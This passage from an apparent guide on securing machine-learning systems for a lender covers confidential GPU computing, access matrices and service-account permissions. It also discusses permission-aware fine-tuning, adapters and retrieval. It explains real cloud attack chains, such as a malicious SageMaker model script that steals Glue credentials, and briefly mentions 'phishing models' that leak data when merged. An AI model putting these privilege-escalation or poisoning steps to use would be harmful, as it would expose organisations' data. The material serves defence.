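The calculations ran at full speed, and the loss came from communication. A program normally sends the GPU a separate command for each small calculation, and encryption raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. One test step used 181 commands, which adds about 181 × 12.25 ≈ 2,200 microseconds, more than half of the 3,700 microseconds the step lost. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as a single command reduced the loss to about 4%. In training, the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encrypting that traffic caused the entire loss.

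Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their best single-GPU result needed a patched version of SGLang, so the lender may lose more than 1% with the unpatched version. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the penalty varied with the workload. On NVIDIA's H200, it was high for short inputs and small batches and shrank as inputs and batches grew. A quiet chatbot that answers one customer at a time may therefore lose more speed than a busy one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important cause of the penalty.

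### What attestation can't detect

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the lender's image contains a version of vLLM with the video flaw, the measurement will still match the expected value. An attacker who exploits the flaw runs code inside the protected memory, where the model and data are already decrypted. A malicious model file that the server loads later has the same effect, unless the measured software checks the file first.

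Each patch changes the measurement, so the lender has to tell its key server to accept the new measurement and reject the old one. If the server still accepts the old measurement, a dishonest provider can start the vulnerable version and receive the key.

Confidential computing would have protected only some of the data exposed in Wiz's tests. An attacker who took over a host through NVIDIA's toolkit couldn't have read the memory of another customer's confidential virtual machine. But Replicate's queue, SAP's file shares and the Kubernetes secrets were outside any customer's virtual machine. Data there stays exposed unless the customer encrypts it before it leaves the protected memory.

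The protection also depends on the chip makers. Anyone who extracted a processor's signing key could forge its reports, and a flaw in its firmware could undermine the isolation. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. Observers may also learn something from the timing and size of messages. In confidential mode, NVIDIA restricts precise timers and turns off some performance-analysis tools to reduce such leaks, but this makes slow programs harder to diagnose.

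The provider can still switch the machine off. If the lender can't tolerate an interruption in its loan decisions, it needs a second provider or some machines of its own.

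## Accounts, roles and permissions in training and serving

At Replicate and DigitalOcean, credentials on one machine gave access to other customers' data. The lender could make a similar mistake inside its own cloud account by giving a program more access than its work requires. To avoid this, the lender has to decide what each person and program may read or change, and work out what each could do indirectly through the others.

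### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of such decisions. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes one with a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object (something to be protected). The cell *M*[*s*, *o*] lists what subject *s* may do to object *o*. If the cell is empty, *s* may do nothing to *o*.

Suppose the lender keeps six objects in cloud storage: its borrower records, the scripts that calculate the model's inputs, the model files, a label that names the production version, the approval threshold, and an audit log of who did what. The example needs only three rights. A subject with *r* may read an object, and one with *w* may add to it, change it or delete it. A subject with *a* may add to an object but can't change or delete what is already there.

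| Subject | Borrower records | Input scripts | Model files | Production label | Threshold | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | r, w | r, w | | | | |
| Researcher | | r | r | r | r | |
| Training job | r, w | r, w | r, w | r, w | r, w | r, w |
| Registry | | | r | r, w | r, w | a |
| Inference server | | r | r | r | r | a |
| Auditor | | r | r | r | r | r |

Most of these rows grant only the permissions the subject needs for its work. The training job's row grants far more than the job needs, because the engineer who set it up picked a ready-made role that covers all storage.

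Systems rarely store the whole table, because a company has so many accounts and files that most cells would be empty. Many systems store each column with its object as an access control list, which lets an administrator see at once who may change the threshold. Others store each row with its subject as a set of capabilities, which work like keys. This makes it easy to see what one subject can access but hard to find everyone with access to the threshold.

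### Roles and attributes

With 20 researchers and six objects, the lender would have to fill in 120 cells. In role-based access control, the lender fills in six cells for a "researcher" role and assigns people to that role. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* describes the Kubernetes version, in which administrators create roles and bind them to users, groups or service accounts.

Roles tend to accumulate permissions, since it is quicker to add a permission to an existing role than to create a new role for a single person. Wildcards, which grant access to everything of a certain kind, make this worse. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a wildcard for all resources also covers types of object that don't exist yet.

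Reusing a deleted account's name has different effects in different systems. In Kubernetes, someone who creates a user with a deleted user's name can inherit that user's rights. In Google Cloud, a service account re-created under an old name has none of the old account's permissions, so Google Cloud advises disabling an account for a while before deleting it.

Attribute-based access control applies a rule to decide each request when it arrives. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a decision based on attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. A lender's rule might let a researcher read a training table if both belong to the same project and her approval hasn't expired. The same rule also covers tables and researchers added later.

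Such rules are harder to audit, because finding out who can read a table means evaluating the rule for every researcher. The attributes also need protection. In Kubernetes, a user who can edit the labels on a namespace (a named division of a cluster) may be able to relax its security policy or bypass its network rules. The lender could reasonably use roles for people's jobs, which rarely change, and attributes for projects and expiry dates.

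### Acting through another account

A service account is both a subject, because it reads and writes things, and an object, because people can use it. Lampson's matrix allowed for this by giving subjects their own columns. The lender's matrix therefore needs another entry, which lets the researcher run code as the training job's account.

This entry gives the researcher more access than it appears to, because she writes the code. She can make a job print the borrower records or overwrite the threshold, because the storage service checks only the training job's account, which has the right to do both.

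In Google Cloud, attaching a service account to a job requires the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission, according to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*. The AWS equivalent is `iam:PassRole`. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* explains that SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, runs a notebook or training job under whatever role its creator passes to it. In Kubernetes, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace can use any service account there. If the lender runs training and inference in one namespace, its researchers can start a job under the inference server's account.

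To find what a subject can really do, the lender combines its row with the rows of every account it can run code as:

*E*[*s*, *o*] = *M*[*s*, *o*] ∪ *M*[*t*₁, *o*] ∪ *M*[*t*₂, *o*] ∪ …

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are all the accounts that *s* can use, including those it can reach through a chain. In Google Cloud, for example, account A can get a token for account C through account B if A has the right permission on B and B has the right permission on C.

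The lender can repair the training job's role by cutting it down to reading the records and scripts and adding new model files. The researcher's effective rights then change as follows:

| Object | Researcher's own row | With the broad job role | With the repaired job role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower records | | r, w | r |
| Input scripts | r | r, w | r |
| Model files | r | r, w | r, a |
| Production label | r | r, w | r |
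| Threshold | r | r, w | r |
| Audit log | | r, w | |

Her own row has four rights, but the broad role gave her twelve. She could have approved every applicant and then deleted the log entries that recorded the approvals. After the repair, she has six rights.

She can still read the borrower records and add model files through the job. She needs both rights to train models on the records, so an accurate review should list her as someone who can read them. The lender can limit the harm by giving the job a table without names and addresses and blocking its outgoing internet connections.

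The data engineer also has indirect rights, although he never submits a job. He can change the input scripts, which run inside both the training job and the inference server. Even with the repaired job role, this access raises his total from four rights to nine. He could also make the inference server return any estimate he chose. To prevent this, the lender can let him propose changes but have a separate release program install them after a colleague reviews them. He then has three rights of his own: to read the records, write the records and read the scripts.

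### Default roles that cover all storage

Cloud providers have supplied roles as broad as the training job's. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined the roles that AWS services created or recommended during setup. SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's account. The default roles for Glue, which prepares data, and for a notebook service for large data jobs had the same access. Ray's setup code for AWS also created a role with full access to storage.

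To show what an attacker could do with the SageMaker role, Aqua's researchers made a Hugging Face model with a file called `inference.py`, which SageMaker runs automatically when it loads the model. Turning off `trust_remote_code` doesn't prevent this, because that setting controls only the Transformers library. The file searched the account for buckets where Glue keeps its scripts and added code to the scripts that would steal the Glue job's credentials the next time the job ran. As with the data engineer's indirect access, this works because anyone who can change a script can act as the account that runs it.

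From Glue, an attacker could then change the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources, adding a role with full administrator rights. This works only if the person who deploys the template has permission to manage roles.

The service should not have had `s3:PutObject`, the permission to write files, on buckets it didn't need. Read access to those buckets put confidentiality at risk, but the attackers needed write access to move from one service to another.

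AWS told Aqua that the services were "operating as expected" but narrowed the default roles and emailed affected customers. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that SageMaker's narrower permissions apply only to newly created roles. According to AWS, the default SageMaker role also includes the `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` policy, which permits certain actions on anything in storage with "aws-glue" in its name. The script buckets in Aqua's demonstration had such names, so administrators should check whether the role can still write to them. Ray's developers had not replied to Aqua when it published.

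Google's Vertex AI service had a similar default. In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, deployed a malicious AI agent in its own project and used it to get the credentials of the account that Google had assigned to the agent. That account could read every storage bucket in the project, which the agent's task did not require. Google rewrote its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own account with fewer permissions.

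XM Cyber found that users with minimal permissions could take over such accounts, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Customers who read the documentation can replace the default account, but most people choose a managed service partly to avoid this kind of work.

Tenable (2025) reports that 77% of organizations using Vertex AI notebooks had at least one notebook running under Google's default Compute Engine account. Unless an administrator prevents it, this account may get the Editor role, which lets it read and change everything in the project. The 77% is a share of organizations, not of notebooks. Tenable attributes such defaults to providers building one service on top of another, so that the new service inherits the older one's settings.

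Google Cloud's main advice is to give each application its own account. A shared account collects the permissions that all its applications need, and nobody can safely delete it when one of them shuts down. The lender should therefore use separate accounts for preparing data, training, testing, running the registry and serving.

### Who can change a decision

Checking only for possible leaks would miss several ways to change loan decisions. At Equifax, a change to the code that calculated inputs was enough to give hundreds of thousands of people wrong scores. The lender can reduce this risk through separation of duties, which means no one can complete a sensitive change alone.

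| Object changed | Effect | Who proposes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scripts | The right model gets wrong inputs | Data engineer | Researcher |
| Production label | A different model makes the estimates | Researcher | Credit-risk manager |
| Threshold | The same estimate leads to a different answer | Credit-risk manager | Head of lending |
| Existing log entries | Earlier changes become harder to find | Nobody | Nobody |

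An approval rule in the registry protects the model only while attackers can't bypass the registry. Someone with write access to storage could edit the threshold file directly. Signed promotion closes this gap. It extends model signing to the threshold and the input scripts, and the programs that use a release check the approvals themselves:

1. The researcher writes a release record with the threshold, a release number, and hashes of the model file and input scripts. She attaches the test results and signs the record.
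2. The credit-risk manager compares the results with those of the current release and adds a second signature. If the threshold is changing, the head of lending signs too.
3. The registry publishes the record and adds an entry to the audit log.
4. The inference server and the decision program check that the required people have signed, that the files match the hashes, and that the release number is higher than the last one. If any check fails, they keep the current release.

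If an intruder changes 0.08 to 0.80 in storage, the signatures no longer match the record and the decision program rejects it. The release number stops an intruder from restoring an old record that the managers did sign, perhaps from a time when the threshold was higher. To return to an older model, the lender signs a new record that names the old files.

The procedure can't stop two colluding employees. It also fails if one administrator can replace the decision program or change the list of accepted signatures, so those changes also need a second person's approval. The manager has to look at what she is signing, and a notice that the new release would raise approvals from 60% to 95% of applicants is much easier to judge than a page of hashes.

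Permission names can also mislead reviewers. In Kubernetes, the `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` sounds read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in any container on the machines it covers, and those commands bypass the cluster's audit log.

The audit log should be in a separate cloud account that the lender's engineers can't administer, and it has to identify people. Google Cloud's logs show which service account took an action but not which application used the account, so changes made through a shared account can be impossible to trace. The lender's scheduler should therefore record who submitted each job and under which account. Elastic has a detection rule for an unusual user passing a role to SageMaker, which may be the first sign that somebody is trying to gain more access.

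### The Microsoft link and the DeepSeek database

Some of the worst mistakes give permissions to people who have no account. In July 2020, researchers in Microsoft's AI division posted a link on GitHub so that anyone could download their image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how the link opened the whole storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

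Members of the public needed permission only to read the model files, not to read the rest of the account or write anywhere. The link gave full control, so a stranger could have deleted or replaced files. Wiz points out that a stranger could also have added malicious code to the models, which used pickle.

The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which is a capability in Lampson's sense. Lampson suggested keeping capabilities where ordinary programs couldn't alter them and the system could control their transfer, but a SAS token is text that anyone can copy. Azure had no list of tokens of this type, because users created them in their own browsers. An administrator who checked the storage account's settings would have seen a private account. Canceling the token meant replacing the key that had signed it, which also canceled every other token signed with that key.

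The token was due to expire on October 5, 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft canceled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) stated that the link exposed no customer data. Its scanner had detected the link earlier, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. Microsoft recommends that such links expire within an hour. Such a short-lived link would be of little use on a public download page, so Wiz's advice to keep shared files in a separate storage account fits this case better.

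The Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database on the internet with no login. Wiz found it in January 2025, within minutes of starting to look. Anyone could open it in a browser and run queries. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the discovery at the end of the month.

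Callers without a login had full control over that database when they should have had no permissions on it. This could have let them alter or delete the logs as well as read them. Wiz avoided intrusive queries, so it didn't test how much damage was possible, and it doesn't report whether anyone else had found the database first.

The contents of the logs made the mistake more serious. If a log contains customers' messages, everyone who can read the log can read the messages. If it contains a key, they may also be able to act as the account it belongs to. The lender's decision log needs only an application number, the estimate, the threshold and the release number. Leaving out the applicant's full form and any credentials lets the auditor do her job without access to borrower records.

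### Official guidance

In April 2024, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The advice applies mainly to organizations that run AI systems built by others, so it fits the lender's chatbot, which uses an openly available model, better than the loan model that the lender trains itself. It refers readers to an earlier set of guidelines for design and development.

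| Practice | Joint guidance |
|---|---|
| Filling in the matrix | Roles, or preferably attributes where feasible |
| Administrators | Separate from ordinary users, with stronger logins and dedicated workstations |
| Changes to code, models and settings | Version control with access limits; hashes and signatures; monitoring for unauthorized changes |
| Logs | Backup storage that nobody can alter |
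| Jobs that run under service accounts | No specific advice |

Most of this agrees with the practices described above. The guidance also recommends two-person control, but for access to model weights rather than changes to decision thresholds, although an attacker may be able to do more harm to a lender by editing a threshold than by copying the model. It lacks advice on service accounts, so a company could follow its guidance on roles and still let every researcher use the permissions of a training job that has more access than it needs.

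NIST is writing more detailed rules, called control overlays, which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The predictive AI overlay is closest to the lender's case.

NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released only an annotated outline of two documents, an overview and the overlay for predictive AI, and took comments until February 13. At the end of May, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no overlays, but NIST had last updated it on January 8, so it would not have shown a later draft. The outline is useful for planning, but a company can't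 claim to comply with it.

### Temporary access and researchers' time

Narrow permissions slow people down because a researcher whose job fails for lack of a permission has to find out which one is missing and ask for it. Aqua found that software projects often attach broad roles to avoid such failures and to save users from choosing individual buckets. Choosing narrow permissions takes effort because different tasks need different ones. In SageMaker, according to AWS, creating a notebook and starting a training job require different permissions.

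Neither the joint guidance nor Google Cloud's advice estimates the time lost, but the lender can make a rough calculation. If 20 researchers each need extra access twice a week and wait 15 minutes each time for a manager, they lose 10 hours a week in total. If a program instead approves the 36 of those 40 requests that match a rule, each within a minute, and the manager handles the other four, the total wait falls to at most 96 minutes.

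Temporary access also shortens the time in which a stolen account is dangerous. A researcher with permanent access to the raw records has it for all 168 hours of the week, while two hours of access twice a week adds up to four hours, or 2.4% of the week. The real benefit is smaller, because a thief can wait for the next approval or request access in the researcher's name. A person should therefore approve access to raw records and production settings, even if a program approves all other requests.

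Google Cloud describes how to build such a system. The lender creates a service account for each task, with only the permissions that the task needs. It also sets up a token broker, a program that issues short-lived tokens for those accounts. When a researcher has to investigate a strange estimate, the broker checks the rule or the manager's approval and gives her a token to read the relevant records. The token expires on its own, so nobody has to remember to revoke her access.

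The same method works for programs. A training job could use one token to copy its training table at the start and another to save the finished model, so the training code that runs in between has no access to storage. The broker can get a token for any of these accounts, so it is the most valuable target in the system. It should run on its own machine and never execute researchers' code.

Software can also help the lender find permissions to remove. Google Cloud compares the permissions an account has with those it has used and recommends a role with fewer permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, a tool that measures the gap between the permissions developers grant to serverless applications (small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) and those the applications need. Records of past use can be misleading for rare tasks. If the lender retrains a model once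 a year, the job's permissions will look unused for most of the year, and an administrator who removes them may not learn of the mistake until the next training run fails.

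## Usage rights over data after a model has learned from it

The lender's token broker can give a training job two hours of access to the borrower records. When the token expires, the job can no longer read the records, but the trained model keeps what it learned from them, possibly for years. The lender therefore also needs usage rights, which are rules on who may use a dataset or model, for what purpose and until when.

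### Who, why and until when

An access matrix can record that a hardship specialist may read a borrower's letter about an illness. It has no place for the condition that she may use the letter only to arrange a repayment plan. A hypothetical set of usage rights for the lender adds these conditions:

| Data | Who may use it | Purpose | Basis | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment histories | Lending and hardship teams | Loan decisions, repayment plans | Loan contract | Seven years after the loan closes |
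| Credit bureau files | Lending team | Loan decisions | The bureau's license | December 31, 2027 |
| Hardship notes | Hardship team | Repayment plans | Borrower's consent | The borrower withdraws consent |
| Responses to offers | Marketing team | New offers | Customer's consent | The customer withdraws consent |

The basis for a usage right determines who can end it. The lender knows years ahead when the bureau's license expires, but a borrower can withdraw consent at any time.

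### Row filters, column masks and tags

Apache Ranger, an open-source program that manages permissions for Hadoop and related software, can enforce much of this table. Its documentation gives an example with 16 customers in five countries. When John, who works in the US, requests every customer record, a row filter returns only the four US customers. A second version of the filter looks up his region and returns seven customers, including the Canadians. Column masks then cut phone numbers to their last four digits, reduce birth dates to the year and blank out surnames. Administrators can also write their own masks, though the documentation's example only reverses the letters of first names, which anyone can undo.

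Dremio's query engine supports these policies. According to its manual page, *Apache Ranger*, the engine replaces the table with an "implicit view" based on the user's permissions before running a query, so the query runs only on data this user may see. The view restricts only access through the engine, so the lender also has to stop users from opening the underlying files directly.

Writing a separate policy for every sensitive column takes a lot of work, and Ranger doesn't accept wildcards in these policies. Cloudera's *Dynamic Tag-Based Column Masking in Hive with Ranger Policies* describes a mask that applies to every column with a certain tag. The tags usually come from Apache Atlas, a catalog of an organization's data. Cloudera says a policy can also depend on whether someone is reading the data after an expiry date. The lender could tag the bureau's scores with the license's last day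 and mask them from then on.

Limits on purpose are harder to enforce because Ranger can check a user's name, group, network address and the time of day, but not why she is running a query. The lender can create a separate account for each purpose and tag the data with its permitted purposes. An employee who works on both repayment plans and offers then has to choose an account. The log records her choice, but she could still misuse what she reads.

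These rules also have to apply when a script copies the data into a new table. A lineage record lists the inputs of each table and model and the job that made it. The platform can use this record to pass tags on to copies, and the lender can use it to find every model that depends on data whose license has expired.

### Two departments and one set of weights

Suppose the lender makes an assistant for its staff by fine-tuning its chatbot's language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents. These include the hardship team's notes and the marketing team's campaign results. A marketing employee asks which customers might want a loan that combines their debts. The assistant suggests people who have recently divorced, because it learned from the hardship notes that divorce often comes before missed payments.

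The employee hasn't opened any hardship notes. The row filters didn't prevent the leak, because the training job had permission to read all the rows and the employee's question never reached the tables. In the Microsoft paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out that such leaks can happen in ordinary use, without the model repeating any document word for word. A filter that searches answers for names and account numbers would miss this leak.

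The lender can't tag the weights as it tags columns, because training mixes the records together. In the simplest form of training, each record *d* changes the weights *w* like this:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* ∇*L*(*w*(old), *d*)

Here *L* is the model's error on the record, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* is the step size. A hardship note changes many weights slightly, and the next campaign report changes many of the same weights. After thousands of steps, no weight reflects only one department's records. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse.

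Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about one record by adding noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. For *k* records, the limit is *e*^(*kε*). With *ε* = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one note but about 22,000 for ten. The lesson about divorce comes from hundreds of notes, so the guarantee gives almost no protection against learning it. Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy for this use partly for that reason and partly because enough noise to protect a whole department's data would make the model useless.

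### A model for people who may read all its documents

Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule instead. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. The same reasoning extends to purposes and dates:

- users of the model = people who may use every training record;
- purposes of the model = purposes that every record permits;
- end date of the model = the earliest end date of any record.

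Under this rule, only the lending team may use a loan model trained on repayment histories and bureau files, and only for loan decisions, until no later than the end of 2027. No one may use the assistant trained on hardship notes and campaign results.

The lender therefore has to choose a group of people and a set of documents together. Bhatt and colleagues describe a method that starts from each existing access list, finds all the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read them all. It then picks the option with the largest number of people multiplied by documents. For a lender with 100 employees, the options might be:

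| People | Documents they may all read | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 employees | 300 handbook pages | 30,000 |
| 10 hardship specialists | 300 handbook pages and 1,000 hardship notes | 13,000 |
| 15 marketing employees | 300 handbook pages and 200 campaign reports | 7,500 |

The method would pick the handbook model, which everyone may use but which contains no information about hardship cases. An administrator can instead name the ten specialists and get the second model. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own documents.

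The rule's advantage is that nobody has to predict what a model might reveal, since its users may already read all of its fine-tuning data. But the rule depends on correct access lists. If someone has accidentally opened a folder of hardship notes to all staff, the notes will go into the handbook model. Permissions also change, so a specialist who moves to marketing has to lose access to the hardship model on the same day.

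### Ten adapters and 1,024 combinations

Training a full model for every group is expensive, so researchers have tried adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*(adapted) = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 64, *B* and *A* together contain 524,288, or about 3% as many. The lender could train a separate adapter on each group's documents and have the inference server load the right one for each caller.

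Training one adapter per group works well for people who belong to only one group. But 10 groups have only 10 adapters and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of permissions, including the one with no rights. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested three solutions in *Permissioned LLMs*. "Activate" runs all of a person's adapters at once and averages their effects. "Merge" combines the adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter for each combination on its groups' pooled documents. Each group is in 512 of the combinations, so Union could require training on that group's documents 512 times instead of once. The real number should be much lower, since a lender with 100 employees needs at most 100 combinations.

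The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five public datasets divided into between three and ten groups. Separating the groups sometimes made the model less accurate. The table gives the share of new questions that Llama answered with exactly the right text:

| Dataset | Groups | One adapter for all the data | One adapter per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, on dangerous technologies | 3 | 60% | 49% |
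| GPQA, on science | 3 | 5% | 4% |
| SimpleQA, on short facts | 10 | 17% | 2% |
| RCV1, news articles | 4 | 17% | 18% |

Performance dropped most on SimpleQA because the dataset is small and split into ten groups, so each adapter learned from only a fraction of the data. Performance did not drop on RCV1, which has far more training data. A department with few documents may therefore get a poor adapter.

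Combining adapters caused further losses. For people with access to two SimpleQA groups, Llama did worse with the wrong adapters than with the right ones by 59 percentage points under Union, 20 under Activate and 18 under Merge. The smaller gaps show that Activate and Merge, which need less compute, had lost much of the specialist knowledge. Activate broke down with more than two groups.

For each question, *AC-LoRA* selects adapters that the user is allowed to use and whose training documents resemble the question, then merges their responses, so no combinations have to be prepared in advance. In its tests on two datasets, it matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters.

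*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici) combines the predictions of two models so that the lower probability limits the result. Suppose a model trained on hardship notes gives a borrower's name a probability of 0.9 as the next word, and the other model gives it 0.001. The harmonic mean, one average with this property, is about 0.002, so the name is very unlikely to appear. The method suits general knowledge that both models share, but even a hardship specialist wouldn't get her own team's facts from it.

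### What combined adapters can reveal

If a person may use two groups' data for the same purpose, an adapter merged from those groups should contain nothing that person couldn't have read. Combining them can still reveal too much in several ways.

The two datasets may be more sensitive together than apart. If hardship notes record illnesses by account number only, and marketing files match account numbers to names, an assistant with both adapters could reveal which borrowers are ill. An employee might be allowed to use each dataset but not to connect them, so the lender needs rules for combinations of datasets as well as for groups.

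A merged adapter is also a single file, so the server can't switch off one group's part of it. If the server gives the merged hardship and marketing adapter to someone with only marketing rights, that person gets the hardship part too. A shared baseline causes a similar problem. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which every group's adapter builds on a common baseline adapter. Any restricted record used to train that baseline could affect everyone's answers.

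An outsider may also be able to work out whose data an adapter was trained on. Both studies measured this with a membership test, which scores each text on signs that the model was trained on it. The result is the chance that a text from the adapter's training data scores higher than one from another group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Jayaraman and colleagues got close to 1 with separate adapters on all five datasets. When they trained one adapter on all the data and only labeled each question with a group, the results were close to 0.5, because the label had little effect on the model's output.

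The two teams interpret the score in opposite ways. For two merged SimpleQA adapters, with the same base model and the same test, Jayaraman and colleagues report 0.92 and treat a high score as proof that the groups are separate. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report 0.61 and treat anything above 0.5 as a leak, so they don't recommend their method for strict isolation. The first interpretation suits an auditor, who can use a high score to confirm that the server loaded the right adapter. The second applies when an outsider can query the adapter and use the score to find out which records it learned from. Neither score measures how often a marketing employee can get facts from a hardship note, which is what the lender most needs to know. The second study's merged Llama adapters answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly, so they are weak evidence about how a useful assistant would behave.

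Merging an adapter or model from a stranger adds another risk. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a "phishing model" that makes the merged model leak private data.

### Retrieval with the caller's rights

The lender can avoid most of these problems by not training on restricted documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents relevant to a question and puts them in the language model's prompt. The search includes hardship notes when the hardship specialist asks about a borrower but excludes them when the marketing employee asks the same question, so the model never receives the notes and can't reveal them to that employee.

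Checking permissions after the search can leave too few results. Suppose the search finds the ten most relevant documents and then removes those the caller isn't allowed to read. If the caller can read 5% of all documents, and permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of half a document remains. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the alternatives. The program can search for many more documents than it needs, which wastes computation, or keep a separate index for every combination of roles, which brings back the problem of 1,024 combinations. The paper recommends dividing the index for people with narrow access and filtering a common index for people with broad access.

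Database rules are the most reliable kind of filter. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which row-level security cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only two queries, which is weak evidence. A stronger reason is that the database applies the same rule every time, whereas an AI filter makes a prediction that can be wrong. *ARBITER* (2025), a system that uses a language model to enforce roles, made the right decision 85% of the time. Another filter in the survey caught only about 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

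A database rule still depends on correct labels. If someone files a hardship note under marketing, the database will return it to the marketing team. The search program must also take the caller's identity from the login, never from the text of the question. If the assistant writes its own database queries, a separate program should check each one against the policy. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues found in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that such a check made refusals more accurate.

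These systems can pass a test for leaks because they failed to find the private fact, not because they applied a permission. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants with access to a person's history would reveal private facts to others, and found that this was often why they didn't. In one system, the search missed the relevant conversation for 76.7% of the forbidden questions, so a better search could have made that assistant less safe. The lender should therefore also test whether permitted users get the right answers.

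Sometimes people other than the person asking also read the answer. If a hardship specialist has the assistant draft an email to a marketing colleague, a search using her access rights could put information about a borrower's illness in the draft. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that the assistant use only documents that every participant may read, unless the person asking explicitly agrees to share more.

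### When permitted and restricted facts share a document

Retrieval filters usually accept or reject a whole document or passage, but a single hardship note may contain both a payment date that the call center needs and a diagnosis that it shouldn't see. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model use only the permitted parts of a document. They used about 16,000 documents from a medical management system, with four roles and four permission levels for each.

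The researchers compared the model's internal values with and without instructions about a user's permissions. Most of the difference lay in a few directions, so they trained a small correction along those directions for each permission level. They measured the share of answers that leaked restricted facts and gave each method an F1 score, which rewards answers for including the permitted facts and penalizes wrong ones:

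| Method | Llama: leaks | Llama: F1 | Qwen: leaks | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT, better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

PERMIT clearly worked better than written instructions, with little loss of accuracy. But a leak rate of 2.5% would mean 25 leaks in 1,000 such requests, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They describe PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control. If the diagnosis is in its own column, the lender should mask that column before the note reaches the model, which removes the risk for that field.

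### When a borrower withdraws permission

With retrieval, the lender can honor a withdrawal of permission quickly by deleting the hardship note, its entry in the search index, and any saved answers or caches that contain it. The system then can't retrieve the note to answer later questions.

A trained model is harder to correct, because deleting the note from the database doesn't change the weights. The lender uses its lineage records to trace the note to the training tables that included it, then to the models and adapters trained on those tables, and finally to any merged versions. Without such records, it would have to suspect every model trained since the note arrived.

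The most reliable remedy is to retrain from a point before the model saw the note. Separate adapters help most here because the lender has to retrain only the hardship adapter and merge it again where needed. With Union, it would have to retrain every combination that includes the hardship group. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments, five passes through a dataset took between several minutes and about ten hours on eight powerful GPUs. At that speed, the lender could retrain the adapter every month without any of the withdrawn notes and retire the old version. Whether a month is soon enough depends on the law and on what the lender promised its borrowers.

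If the new adapter performs badly and an engineer restores last month's version, the system will again use an adapter trained on the withdrawn notes. The model registry should therefore block any version whose training data includes a withdrawn record.

Unlearning aims to avoid retraining by adjusting the weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the record. It is hard to prove that this has worked, because testers who can't get the borrower's story out of the model may not have found the right question. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit is only as good as the best membership test available, and the same applies to tests of unlearning. Telling the model in its prompt not to mention the borrower takes less effort but leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining is the better choice for a small adapter, while unlearning makes more sense for a large base model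 that would take months to train again.

### Licenses, gated downloads and encrypted weights

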